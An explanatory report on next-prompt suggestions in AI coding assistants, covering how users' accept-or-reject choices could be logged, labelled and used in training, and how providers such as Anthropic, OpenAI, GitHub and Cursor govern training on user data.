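# Training on accepted and rejected next-prompt suggestions

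## What a next-prompt suggestion is and how a choice can train a model

A next-prompt suggestion is a prediction of the next message a user will send to an AI assistant. The software shows it to the user, who can send it, edit it or ignore it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant edits the file and stops, and about a third of a second later the words "run the tests" appear in grey in the empty input box. Pressing Tab turns the grey words into ordinary text, ready to send, and typing something else makes them disappear. This example comes from *Followup Suggestions*, the manual page for this feature in Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding assistant.

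Either way, the software can record whether the user accepted a piece of text that a model wrote, a record this report calls the accept-or-reject bit. AI companies spend large sums asking people which of two model outputs they prefer, because they can train on the answers. A Tab press looks like a similar answer, and it costs almost nothing to collect. How similar it is depends on what the provider wants to train.

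### Grey text and clickable rows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works in nearly the same way. According to Claude Code's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Tab or the right arrow key places the suggestion in the input box, Enter then sends it, and typing dismisses it. In Qwen Code, pressing Enter once can also accept and send the suggestion.

The model that writes the suggestions (the suggester) is often the same model that answers the user (the assistant), but it doesn't have to be. Claude Code gets each suggestion by sending a short background request to the model the session is already using. Qwen Code does the same by default but lets the user choose a smaller, faster model instead. The suggester doesn't need special training. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what users think while they talk to language models, gets a general model to predict the user's next message with an instruction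 of four short sentences that asks for one likely message and no explanation.

Baidu's and ByteDance's chat assistants show suggested prompts as buttons. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Baidu's version, which puts three follow-ups under an answer. In its example, a user asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism, and the assistant suggests "Does fasting improve insulin sensitivity?", "Best fasting methods for beginners" and "Fasting and muscle preservation tips". For creative writing, it shows about eight short instructions, such as "shorter" or "more elegant". *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's assistant Cici, which also shows three suggestions, in an ordered list.

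A click on the third button is also evidence about the first two, since the user had all three on screen and passed over two. A response to grey text is evidence about only one suggestion. The accept rates also measure different things. Yin and colleagues divide clicks by the number of rows shown, not by the number of suggestions, and *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), on another large assistant, also measures clicks on the row as a whole. If users click one button in 12% of rows of three, the average suggestion has an accept rate of 4%, so the 12% should not be compared with the accept rate of a single grey suggestion.

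A user's choice also doesn't always show whether the suggestion predicted their next message. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines next-query prediction as forecasting what the user will actually ask next, and distinguishes it from query suggestion that aims to produce clicks. The forecasting is hard. On the paper's 0-to-100 scale, a guess that shares the real message's topic but asks a different question scores 50. The best score from automated judges was 50.72, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, on conversations already screened for predictability. The fasting user may click the button about insulin sensitivity without having thought of the topic until the button appeared. A programmer who ignores the grey "run the tests" and types "run tests" is recorded as rejecting the suggestion, even though it predicted the request correctly.

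### Post-training and the three steps of RLHF

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is everything the developer does after that to make the model usable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

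Developers combine several methods in post-training. They give the model good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), train it on human preferences, and reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training on preferences, and it was central to the standard recipe when ChatGPT came out. Lambert describes it as one stage among many by 2026, and the developers of the leading models no longer publish their full recipes.

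RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions. In OpenAI's version, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), paid labellers mark which of several outputs for the same prompt they prefer.

The developer then fits a reward model to those judgements. This is a second model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring output $A$ to output $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores, $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$:

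$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each is equally likely to be picked. If their scores differ by 1, about 73% of people would pick the higher-scored output, and if they differ by 2, about 88% would. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

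The last step updates the policy, meaning the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy writes outputs for a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$. Lambert reduces the family of algorithms to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make output $y$ more likely. $\Psi$ measures how good the output was. If it is positive, the update makes the output more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce bad outputs that score well.

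### Where one bit can enter

One way to train on users' choices is to use them in place of paid comparisons. Yin and colleagues trained a reward model for Cici's suggestions on 950,000 pairs, each pairing a suggestion that a user clicked with one that the same user ignored. Buying judgements on that scale is expensive. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract with a data vendor, which costs roughly $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries, and the buyer should expect to throw away much of the early output. A provider collects clicks just by running its service, but it can't instruct users as it would paid labellers, who work from pages of guidance on what counts as better. Someone who clicks a suggestion wants to get on with a conversation and has not agreed to judge anything.

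The other way to train on choices is to drop the reward model and set $\Psi$ directly from each choice, using a positive number for an acceptance and a negative one for a rejection. The code editor Cursor trains its Tab completion feature along these lines. This removes one source of error, because the reward comes from a person's action and not from a model's guess at it. But a user has to see an output before it can get a reward, whereas a reward model can score many suggestions without showing them to anyone.

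Grey text fits the second route more easily than the first, since a suggestion shown alone can't form a pair. *ToolRec* (2026), on query suggestions in an on-device assistant, left training methods that need pairs out of its comparison because matched good and bad suggestions for the same input were impractical to obtain. Other methods accept single verdicts. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button "a single bit" and names one such method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. A Tab press carries the same amount of information, but it is implicit feedback that someone else has to interpret, whereas a thumb is an opinion the user chose to give about an answer.

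### Three things the bit could train

Whose behaviour does the bit grade? The format of a suggestion leaves this open. ClaudeCode, a third-party software package that passes on Claude Code's output (and differs from it in name only by a space), documents the message that carries a suggestion: a type, the suggested text, an identifier for the message and one for the session. It has no field for what the user did next. A provider who wanted to train on choices would need to log more than this, perhaps something like the following invented entry:

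```
context:       assistant edited parse_date() and reported the bug fixed
suggestion:    "run the tests"
shown:         yes
accepted:      no
next message:  "undo that, you changed the wrong function"
```

The user's choice not to take "run the tests" is direct evidence about the suggester's output, so training should make that suggestion somewhat less likely in similar contexts. The last line is more useful than the accept-or-reject bit because it records what the user wanted to say, and a developer could train the suggester to produce it. Baidu's and ByteDance's published systems both train the suggester.

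Another candidate is the rule that decides whether to show a suggestion at all. Here it decided to show one, which caused a small distraction with no benefit. When the rule withholds a suggestion, the user has nothing to accept or reject, so the log can reveal needless interruptions but not missed opportunities. Xiaobu, a phone assistant made by OPPO that suggests queries before the user has written anything, has the same gap. *InitGen* (2026) notes that click feedback exists only for the candidates that are shown after filtering and ranking. A display rule can also respond to choices without training any model. Claude Code shows suggestions less often once a user has left many in a row unused, and returns to the usual frequency when the user takes one.

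The assistant is the hardest of the three to train this way, because the bit records whether the user accepted the suggestion, not whether the assistant's answer was good. In the entry above, the user's message shows that the fix was bad. If the last line were "great, commit it" instead, the bit would still be a no, even though the fix was good. An acceptance is no easier to interpret, since a programmer may accept a suggestion to run the tests because the fix looks right or because it looks doubtful. Qwen Code also filters out suggestions such as "looks good" and "thanks", whose acceptance would come closest to rating the answer. By contrast, the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and, Lambert writes, uses the selections for fine-tuning. Its users choose among the outputs that the company wants to improve.

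These targets can conflict when the same model writes both the suggestions and the answers, as in Claude Code and in Qwen Code's default setting. If a provider updated that model's weights to make its suggestions more acceptable, its answers might also change. Training a separate copy for suggestions avoids this problem but requires running a second model.

### The comparison with code completion

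The closest well-documented equivalent is code completion, where an editor shows the next few words or lines of a program in grey. It works the same way and uses the same key, Tab, to accept a suggestion. In SQL files in Snowflake's editor, for example, Tab has accepted AI suggestions since July 2026, while Enter accepts the older completions from a catalogue, according to *AI code suggestions in Workspaces (General availability)* (2026). Programmers accept or ignore such suggestions many times an hour, and each choice concerns a short text in a known context. Much of what the makers of completion tools have learned about timing, display and reward should therefore apply to next-prompt suggestions.

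A next-prompt suggestion is written in the user's voice, whereas a code completion continues a file and has no particular speaker. Qwen Code therefore has to filter out candidates that begin with "Let me..." or "I'll..." because they sound like the assistant. A suggestion may also be a statement, a command or a question, and the model in *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) classifies the next message as one of these before writing it.

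With a coding agent, suggested commands matter most, because the agent will carry them out. Qwen Code allows one-word suggestions for common commands such as "commit" and "push", so one press of Enter can start the agent sending code to a shared repository. An experimental setting, off by default, starts executing a suggestion before the user submits it. A programmer can judge three suggested lines of code by reading them, but most of what makes "run the tests" a good or bad suggestion happens after the programmer accepts it, when the choice has already been logged.

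## Recording the user's choice and turning it into a label

A log entry of "accepted: no" may mean that the programmer read the suggestion and didn't want it, that they were looking at another window, or that there was no suggestion to see. In GitLab's editor extension, the service that supplied code suggestions sometimes returned an empty one, and the telemetry (a program's automatic records of its own use) counted it as shown. GitLab's *refactor(telemetry): Stop reporting show events for empty suggestions* gave these cases a separate event. Without that fix, every empty reply lowers the accept rate and adds a false rejection to the data.

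A sensible label therefore depends on what happened to the suggestion before the user pressed a key. Qwen Code is a good example because its code is open and its documentation covers most of the process.

### Before anything appears on screen

Qwen Code generates a suggestion only after the assistant has finished responding, and only if the conversation contains at least two model turns and the latest response has no errors. It doesn't generate one while a confirmation dialog is waiting, such as a request for permission to run a shell command, or in plan mode, in which the assistant analyses the task but changes nothing. Scripts that run Qwen Code without an interactive screen get no suggestions.

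Most of these conditions leave a gap in the data. The two-turn minimum removes whatever users would have accepted after the first answer. The error condition removes messages like "try again" or "use the older version of the library", so the log has no examples of how users choose to recover from a failure. Plan mode removes reactions to plans, such as "go ahead, but skip step 3". The dialog condition probably loses little data, since a user who has to answer yes or no isn't about to write a message.

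Claude Code also skips suggestions after errors, in plan mode and, in some sessions, after the first turn. Some of its other conditions are unrelated to what the user might want next. It skips a suggestion when the prompt cache is cold, meaning that the program can't reuse the processing already done on the conversation. It also skips suggestions for accounts close to their usage limit, so the log has less data from heavy users when they are working most. In a team of agents, only the lead agent's session shows suggestions by default, so the log contains little data on how people direct the other agents.

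Qwen Code's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists 12 filter rules that each suggestion must pass after the model writes it. Besides the bans on praise and on the assistant's own voice, the rules require 2 to 12 words (2 to 30 characters in Chinese, Japanese or Korean) and fewer than 100 characters. Slash commands, which start with a slash and call a built-in function, may be a single word. The rules also reject formatting, multiple sentences, error messages, labels such as "Suggestion:" and remarks such as "nothing to suggest".

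Because of the length rule, the log can't show whether users would accept a detailed 20-word request, although people do write such requests. The ban on praise removes remarks that the user might well have typed. The rules against labels and the assistant's voice remove text that no user would want to send, but they also keep the suggester's mistakes out of the log. Suppose one model begins half its suggestions with "Let me..." and another never does. If their remaining suggestions are equally good, both models have the same accept rate, because users never see the faulty half of the first model's output. A developer can see the difference only by logging the discarded suggestions and the rule that stopped each one.

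Filters also make mistakes. The release notes *QwenLM/qwen-code v0.19.7* list a fix that makes Qwen Code's multiple-sentences rule ignore abbreviations. Before that, the full stops in "e.g." could presumably make one sentence look like two. An earlier audit corrected how the rule against praise recognizes where words begin and end. A careless pattern for "great", for instance, also matches "greater". Each correction lets through suggestions that users of older versions never saw, so every log row should include the program's version number.

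Some suggestions come from the assistant's answer rather than the suggester's own prediction. If the answer contains an explicit tip, such as "Tip: type post comments to publish findings", Qwen Code extracts the action and offers that. Training the suggester on a user's acceptance of this suggestion would reward it for text the assistant wrote, so the log needs a field for where the text came from.

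### Is the feature switched on?

Qwen Code's own sources conflict on whether suggestions are on by default. The manual page lists them as on, as did the settings page in May 2026. But a month earlier, *fix(cli): disable follow-up suggestions by default* (tanzhenxin, 2026) had changed the code so that suggestions stay off unless the user turns them on. A weekly update from Qwen Code likewise gives instructions for enabling the feature by adding a line to a settings file. The code determines what the program does, so the default is off unless a later release has reversed the change.

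The reason for the change, as tanzhenxin explains, is that most users sign in with a Qwen account and have no separate fast model for suggestions. According to the manual, suggestions then fall back to the main model, but in practice the extra request either failed silently or returned a poor result that the program never displayed. A log that counted every request as a displayed suggestion would have recorded many rejections from people who had never seen one.

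When suggestions are off by default, the only users who get them are those who edited a settings file to turn them on. These users probably like suggestions more than other people do, so their accept rate is a poor guide to how often everyone else would accept them. Claude Code has a milder version of this problem because it leaves suggestions off by default in sessions that don't fetch feature flags (switches that a provider sets remotely), including sessions that reach the model through a third-party provider. Suggestions can also be off in the first session after installation, before the flags have arrived, so the log may not include some people's first impressions.

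### What the program can observe

Qwen Code can record when the grey suggestion text appears and when it disappears, whether because the user accepted it, started typing or triggered a new model turn. But it can't detect whether the user read the suggestion. The table gives a label for each case.

| What happens | What the program can record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns nothing, or a filter drops the text | The reason | None, since the user had no choice to make |
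| The user starts typing before the text appears | Time of the first key | None |
| The user presses Enter on the grey text | Key and delay | Accepted |
| The user presses Tab or Right Arrow, then sends the text unchanged | Keys, delay, message sent | Accepted |
| The user presses Tab, edits the text and sends it | Both versions | Accepted with edits |
| The user presses Tab, then deletes everything | Keys, next message | Rejected after reading |
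| The user types something else after a pause | Delay, message sent | Probably rejected |
| The user types something else at once | Delay, message sent | Probably unread |
| The session ends without a key press | Time on screen | Unknown |

Typing over the grey text is the hardest case to label, because users also do this whenever they start their own message. Other features give the user a separate way to refuse. In the coding assistant Qoder, Tab accepts a suggested code edit and Escape rejects it. Claude Code has an optional feature called "You should know", which points out things the user may have missed. The user can answer each note with "Knew this already" or "Dismiss", which separates correct but unnecessary notes from unwelcome ones. This distinction would be just as useful for next-prompt suggestions.

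Without a reject key, a developer has to infer from timing whether the user rejected a suggestion or never read it. Someone who starts typing a fifth of a second after the text appears can hardly have read it, while someone who waits four seconds may have. Window focus is another clue. Qwen Code can show a short recap when the user returns to a terminal that has been out of focus for five minutes, so it can already detect when the user has switched away.

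Some users write their next message before a suggestion can appear, since Claude Code lets them type while the assistant is still working. It passes a queued message to the assistant between steps or sends it as soon as the turn ends. A suggestion generated after such a turn should get no label, because there is no empty box for it to appear in and the user isn't waiting for an idea.

Logging the key instead of what it did is also a mistake. In Claude Code, Tab can complete a command or a file path as well as accept a suggestion. A new session also starts with a grey example command, which the program chooses from the project's history and not as a prediction of the next message. Another mistake is failing to log one of the keys that accept suggestions, which makes users who prefer that key appear to reject everything. Qwen Code's audit found and fixed a telemetry problem with the Right Arrow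 key, which accepts suggestions just as Tab does.

Claude Code can also pass suggestions to another program instead of displaying them itself. That program may show, change or discard the text, so only it can supply the label. Qwen Code's web component has a hook for reporting outcomes.

### How long to wait for an answer

A row stays open until the user acts, and a developer may not want to wait. RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, uses a time limit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes modifying Continue, an open-source coding plugin, to report what users do with code completions. A completion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

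The ten-second rule is easy to program and produces a label quickly, which helps when new choices go straight into training. But RLinf didn't test it on people. A language model graded the completions for its reported results, so those results don't show how often the rule mislabels a real user's choice.

The error can be large. Suppose users would accept 30 out of 100 suggestions with unlimited time, but would press Tab for 15 of those only after the tenth second. The log then shows 15 acceptances and 85 rejections, and 15 of those rejections, about 18%, are wrong. Most of these errors involve slow readers, such as people working in a second language, and suggestions that need some thought. A model trained on the labels would learn to avoid suggestions that people accept after thinking about them.

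A ten-second limit may be long enough for a suggestion of a few words of code at the cursor, where the programmer is already looking. But a next-prompt suggestion appears under an answer that the user may still be reading. If the answer takes 40 seconds to read, the rule counts the suggestion as accepted only when the user takes it before finishing the answer. If the user reads the whole answer to check a bug fix and then presses Tab to accept "run the tests", the rule labels the suggestion as rejected.

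Next-prompt suggestions don't really need a time limit, because the grey text can stay until the user does something. The program can close the row when the user sends a message or ends the session, and record the delay as a number. A developer can then apply a ten-second cut-off later, which would be impossible if the log contained only true and false.

### Eight rows and two accept rates

In the invented log below, all eight suggestions appeared on screen. The strict rule counts a suggestion as accepted if the user sent it unchanged. The loose rule counts it as accepted if the user pressed an accept key, even if they then rewrote the text.

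| Row | Suggestion | What the user did | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | Pressed Tab after 14 seconds and sent it | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | commit this | Pressed Enter after 2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | add a test for empty dates | Pressed Tab after 6 seconds, changed "empty" to "invalid" and sent it | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | push to main | Pressed Tab after 3 seconds, deleted it and sent "show me the diff first" | 0 | 1 |
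| 5 | run the tests | Typed "run tests" after 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | update the README | Typed "undo that" after 4 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | fix the other warnings | Closed the session after 1 second | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | check the time parser too | Switched windows, came back after 20 minutes and asked about something else | 0 | 0 |

The accept rate is 2/8, or 25%, under the strict rule and 4/8, or 50%, under the loose one. The reported rate might therefore double just because someone changed the rule.

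The loose and strict rules differ only on rows 3 and 4, which shouldn't have the same label. In row 3, the suggestion saved the user some typing and had one wrong word out of six. Row 4 is the clearest rejection in the table because the user evidently looked at the suggestion before deleting it, yet it counts as an acceptance under the loose rule. The strict rule correctly labels row 4 a rejection, but it also labels row 3 a rejection, as if the whole suggestion were wrong.

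A developer can separate the two cases by comparing the suggestion with the message the user sent. In row 3 the user kept five of the six suggested words, and in row 4 the user kept none of the three. The comparison also identifies row 5, where the user typed almost exactly what the suggester predicted. The developer could store the share of words kept as a graded label. But word counts can also mislead, because "delete the old file" and "keep the old file" have three of their four words in common but opposite meanings.

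Rows 7 and 8 are probably not rejections. Without them, the strict rate rises to 2/6 (33%) and the loose rate to 4/6 (67%). A ten-second limit turns row 1 into a rejection, which lowers the strict rate over all eight rows to 1/8 (12.5%) and the loose rate to 3/8 (37.5%). The same eight events can give an accept rate anywhere from 12.5% to 67%, depending on choices that may go unreported when the rate is published, so it is safer to store the events and label them afterwards.

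### What Qwen Code records

Qwen Code comes fairly close to doing this. Its implementation status page lists a ten-field telemetry event for suggestions, without naming the fields, and keystroke tracking in the command-line program. A separate seven-field event covers the experimental early execution of suggestions.

Qwen Code's general telemetry manual, *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, doesn't list the suggestion event among the logged events. The telemetry it describes is off by default. When a user or company turns it on, the data goes to an address on the same machine unless they choose another. The telemetry then records a session identifier and, unless they turn this off, the text of each message the user sends. Anyone who also had the text of the suggestions could use the identifier to match each suggestion with the message that followed, though a provider might not be allowed to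 train on the result.

The same manual has a better set of labels for decisions about tool use. When the assistant proposes using a tool, for example to run a command, Qwen Code logs the decision as "accept", "reject", "auto_accept" or "modify". "Modify" would have been the right label for row 3. "Auto_accept" distinguishes actions approved by a setting from those approved by a person. A suggestion log would need a similar label if a program ever sent suggestions without asking the user.

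The text of a suggestion is easy to lose. The developer wenshao (2026) found in *fix(core): prevent followup suggestion I/O from appearing in tool call UI* that background requests for suggestions were appearing in users' session records as tool calls. The proposed fix keeps the requests and replies out of those records and only counts the tokens (fragments of text) they use. Users get a cleaner history, but developers could no longer rebuild a training example from the session file, so the suggestion event itself would have to include the text and a pointer to the conversation that led to it.

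### When past rejections reduce future data

When a user keeps ignoring suggestions, Claude Code shows fewer of them and displays the notice "Showing fewer prompt suggestions · use one to bring them back". This changes the accept rate even if the suggestions themselves stay the same.

A higher acceptance rate can make the suggester look better when it hasn't improved. Suppose 100 users accept 30% of suggestions, another 100 accept 2%, and each user reaches ten points in a day where a suggestion could appear. If the program shows one every time, users accept 320 out of 2,000, or 16%. If it shows the second group only a fifth as many, that group sees 200 and accepts 4, so the total becomes 304 out of 1,200, or 25%. The rate rises only because the program shows fewer suggestions to the users who rarely accept them.

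A developer can correct for this if the program withholds suggestions at random and logs the probability of showing each one. In the example, each row from the second group would count five times, which would bring the rate back to 16%. The method doesn't work where the probability is zero, as it is after an error or in plan mode, because there are no rows to count more heavily. To learn about those situations, the provider would have to show some suggestions there.

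The notice can also affect the labels directly. A user who wants suggestions back has a reason to accept the next one whatever it is, and may then delete it. The loose rule still counts this as a success. If the log records the notice as an event, a developer can at least find these acceptances and set them aside. Users can also set an environment variable (a setting outside the program) that keeps suggestions at the usual frequency. Their rows should also be marked, because these users keep seeing suggestions no matter how many they ignore.

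## Which records providers may train on

A provider that has logged every suggestion and every key press may still have no right to train on the log. Providers sort the data they collect into categories and set different rules for each. GitHub's privacy statement for business users of Copilot, its coding assistant, has the usual categories, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. "Prompts" are what the user sends, along with context, and "suggestions" are what the model returns. "Feedback data" means thumbs up or down, comments and support tickets. "User engagement data" covers error messages, system logs, usage figures and "accepted or dismissed completions", with pseudonyms in place of names.

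A record of whether a user accepted or rejected a suggestion is engagement data, which is a form of telemetry. The prompts and suggestions needed to interpret that record are conversation content, which often has different permissions.

### What the bit can do without the conversation

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says that when companies use Copilot in a code editor, GitHub doesn't keep their prompts or suggestions but keeps the engagement data for two years. Months later, a record could still show that a user dismissed a completion, but not what the completion was.

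That is enough to set a display threshold. Let $p$ be the chance that a user accepts a suggestion, $b$ the benefit of an accepted one and $c$ the cost of the distraction when the user ignores it. Showing the suggestion pays on average if $pb > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the benefit of an acceptance is nine times the harm of a distraction, the threshold is a 10% acceptance rate. A user who accepted 3 of the last 60 suggestions is at 5%, so the program should show that user fewer. This calculation requires only counts. If the program also logs the suggester's confidence as a number, a developer can find the score below which people rarely accept suggestions and hide those suggestions.

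Training the suggester takes more than the accept-or-reject bit, which supplies only the measure of quality, $\Psi$, in Lambert's update rule. The developer also needs the suggestion $y$ and the conversation $x$. Without $y$, there is no output to make more or less likely. With $y$ but not $x$, the model can learn which suggestions are popular in general. It might learn that people accept "commit this" more often than "undo that", though "commit this" is bad advice just after an edit that broke the program.

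JetBrains, which makes code editors, gives the same reason for asking users to share more than telemetry. Anonymous telemetry shows how people use its features but not how the AI performs on real tasks, so the company also wants edit histories, prompts and responses.

A provider that still has the conversation can often join the two kinds of data by session identifier. Whether it may do so depends on what it promised the user.

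### Whose conversations providers train on

Anthropic trains new models on data from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans when the user's model-improvement setting is on. Anthropic's *Data usage*, its data policy for Claude Code, says this includes coding sessions from those accounts. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the setting is on and 30 days if it is off. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company may use the entire conversation, but not incognito chats or the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. Even when the setting is off, Anthropic may train its misuse-detection models on conversations it flags for safety review.

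For business customers the default is the opposite. Anthropic doesn't train generative models on code or prompts that Team, Enterprise and API customers send to Claude Code, unless the customer chooses to provide them. An administrator can opt in a whole organization by joining the Development Partner Program.

OpenAI also separates individuals from businesses, but it trains on individuals' data unless they opt out. *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments", so a programmer who wants to opt out of everything has to visit two settings pages.

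GitHub made a similar change on April 24, 2026. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains on prompts, outputs, code snippets and context from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. The change doesn't apply to Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on whatever Copilot processes while someone works in one, which may include part of a file the programmer asks about.

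Cursor controls training on all customer data with one setting, Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, it doesn't train on this data when the mode is on, but may store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions" when it's off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off.

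A provider may also keep data that it has no permission to train on. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had arranged for it to keep nothing (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). The stated purpose is safety. In November, Anthropic began testing a way to detect sophisticated misuse that is compatible with zero retention (*Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta*, 2026). A provider would still need a separate basis for training on any record of suggestions in such a 30-day store.

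### Changing one's mind

Opting out rarely reverses earlier data collection or training. If a user turns Anthropic's setting off, the company stops using that person's stored chats in future training runs, but the data stays in runs that have already started and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations. GitHub stops collecting data from the moment of the opt-out. JetBrains, the most explicit about old data, says it may keep training on what it has already collected until the data expires after a year, and may keep using the resulting models after that, though it promises a way to have data removed on request.

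Before every training run, a developer has to check each user's current setting, not just the permission logged when the user pressed Tab, and know which rule the provider promised to follow. Suppose a user accepts 200 suggestions in March and opts out in April, and the provider starts a training run in May. Under Anthropic's rule for stored chats, the provider would have to leave out all 200, but under JetBrains' rule for detailed data it could include them.

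### When feedback overrides an opt-out

If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, the provider may still train on the conversation. When someone clicks thumbs up or down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity and may train on it. OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation after a rating, even if the user has opted out.

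The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and bug reports an exception to the rule against training on commercial data. An employee who rates a response could therefore release a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise keep out of training, so owners of Team and Enterprise plans can remove the rating button. OpenAI lets an organization decide whether its members see a thumbs-down button in Playground, a page where developers try out models. Clicking the button can share the conversation so far.

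ConductAtlas' *Feedback Stores Entire Conversation* objects that nobody would reasonably expect a casual click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to store a full conversation. The objection has some force, since the button seems to rate only one answer. But a rating without the conversation is a single bit without context, so a company that wants to learn from ratings needs the text, though it could ask users before collecting it.

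Claude Code occasionally shows a survey question, "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic records only the user's rating. The program may then ask for permission to upload the session transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months if the user agrees. Anthropic states that survey responses, including these transcripts, "cannot be used to train our AI models".

In 2025, a blogger who had opted out of training wrote *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* after pressing the key to dismiss the survey and getting a message of thanks for the feedback. The blogger feared that even a dismissal might count as feedback and release the session for training. Anthropic's current policy rules this out. In the same post, the blogger asked a harder question about whether starting the next message with "Good job. Now..." counts as feedback under OpenAI's terms.

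It is similarly unclear whether pressing Tab to accept a suggestion counts as feedback. The providers' examples of feedback are actions people take to give an opinion, such as clicking a thumb or filing a report, and Anthropic's business terms refer to feedback that customers "explicitly report". Someone who accepts the suggestion "run the tests" is saving a few keystrokes. If a provider treated that as feedback, a programmer who had opted out of training would repeatedly release conversations for training without meaning to comment on anything. None of these policies lists accepting a suggestion as an example of feedback, and a provider that wanted to treat it as feedback would do well to say so beforehand.

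Sharma reports in *Claude Code verbraucht Tokens der Nutzer für eigene Fehlerberichte* (2026) that since August Claude Code has also drafted feedback reports itself by default, for example when a tool keeps failing. The drafts use the user's tokens, which annoyed some users, but Claude Code sends them to Anthropic only if the user agrees.

### What the policies state about accepted and ignored suggestions

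Claude Code must keep some count of ignored suggestions to adjust how often it shows new ones. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the feature whether this count leaves the user's machine, and it doesn't mention suggestions in its data policy. The policy describes telemetry on "latency, reliability, and usage patterns", which contains no code or file paths and which users can switch off. "Usage patterns" could include accepted suggestions, but Anthropic doesn't list what the term covers. These documents therefore provide no evidence of whether Anthropic trains on users' responses to suggestions.

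In a 2025 description of Claude Code's analytics dashboard, Anthropic defines "suggestion accept rate" as the percentage of times that users accept the assistant's use of file-editing tools. The metric does not measure how often users accept the suggestions shown as grey text in the input box.

Accepted suggestions can also enter training without a log of users' choices. When a user accepts a suggestion and sends it, it becomes an ordinary user message in a conversation that Anthropic may train on if the model-improvement setting is on. Ignored suggestions never become messages. The training data would therefore contain more of the suggester's phrasing presented as human writing, unless the developer marked which messages began as suggestions.

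OpenAI's policy doesn't mention accepted or ignored suggestions either. GitHub is more specific. Its 2021 telemetry terms for the Copilot preview listed suggestions "accepted, modified and accepted, or dismissed", and people had to agree to that collection to join the waiting list. GitHub's announcement of the 2026 change lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data it may train on. The list doesn't name dismissed outputs, though a broader item, interactions with Copilot's features, may include them. If it doesn't, GitHub would have only examples for a model to imitate. The terms mainly concern code and chat, but a suggested next message would presumably count as an output too.

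Cursor's term "editor actions" is vaguer, but it plainly covers pressing Tab in an editor. Cursor has also published an account of training its Tab completions on users' choices, so in this case the broad wording describes a known practice.

| Provider | Individual accounts | How to opt out | Business accounts | Responses to suggestions in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains if the setting is on | Privacy settings | No training by default, except on feedback | Not mentioned |
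| GitHub Copilot | Trains by default | Copilot settings | Excluded | Accepted and modified outputs named, dismissed ones not |
| OpenAI | Trains by default | Privacy portal or data controls | No training by default | Not mentioned |
| Cursor | Trains if Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode on by default for teams | "Editor actions" |

### The dispute over defaults

The providers argue that models improve when they learn from real use. Anthropic introduced the consumer setting in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), where it wrote that users' data would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The data would also help detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer harmless conversations flagged by mistake.

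GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees over the year before its change, and it reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It gives no figures, and acceptance rates can change for reasons that have little to do with quality. Still, a model trained on programmers' real work plausibly predicts that work better than one trained on public code and hand-written samples. The result is a reason to want the data, but it doesn't settle whether to train on it by default, because GitHub could have asked people to opt in.

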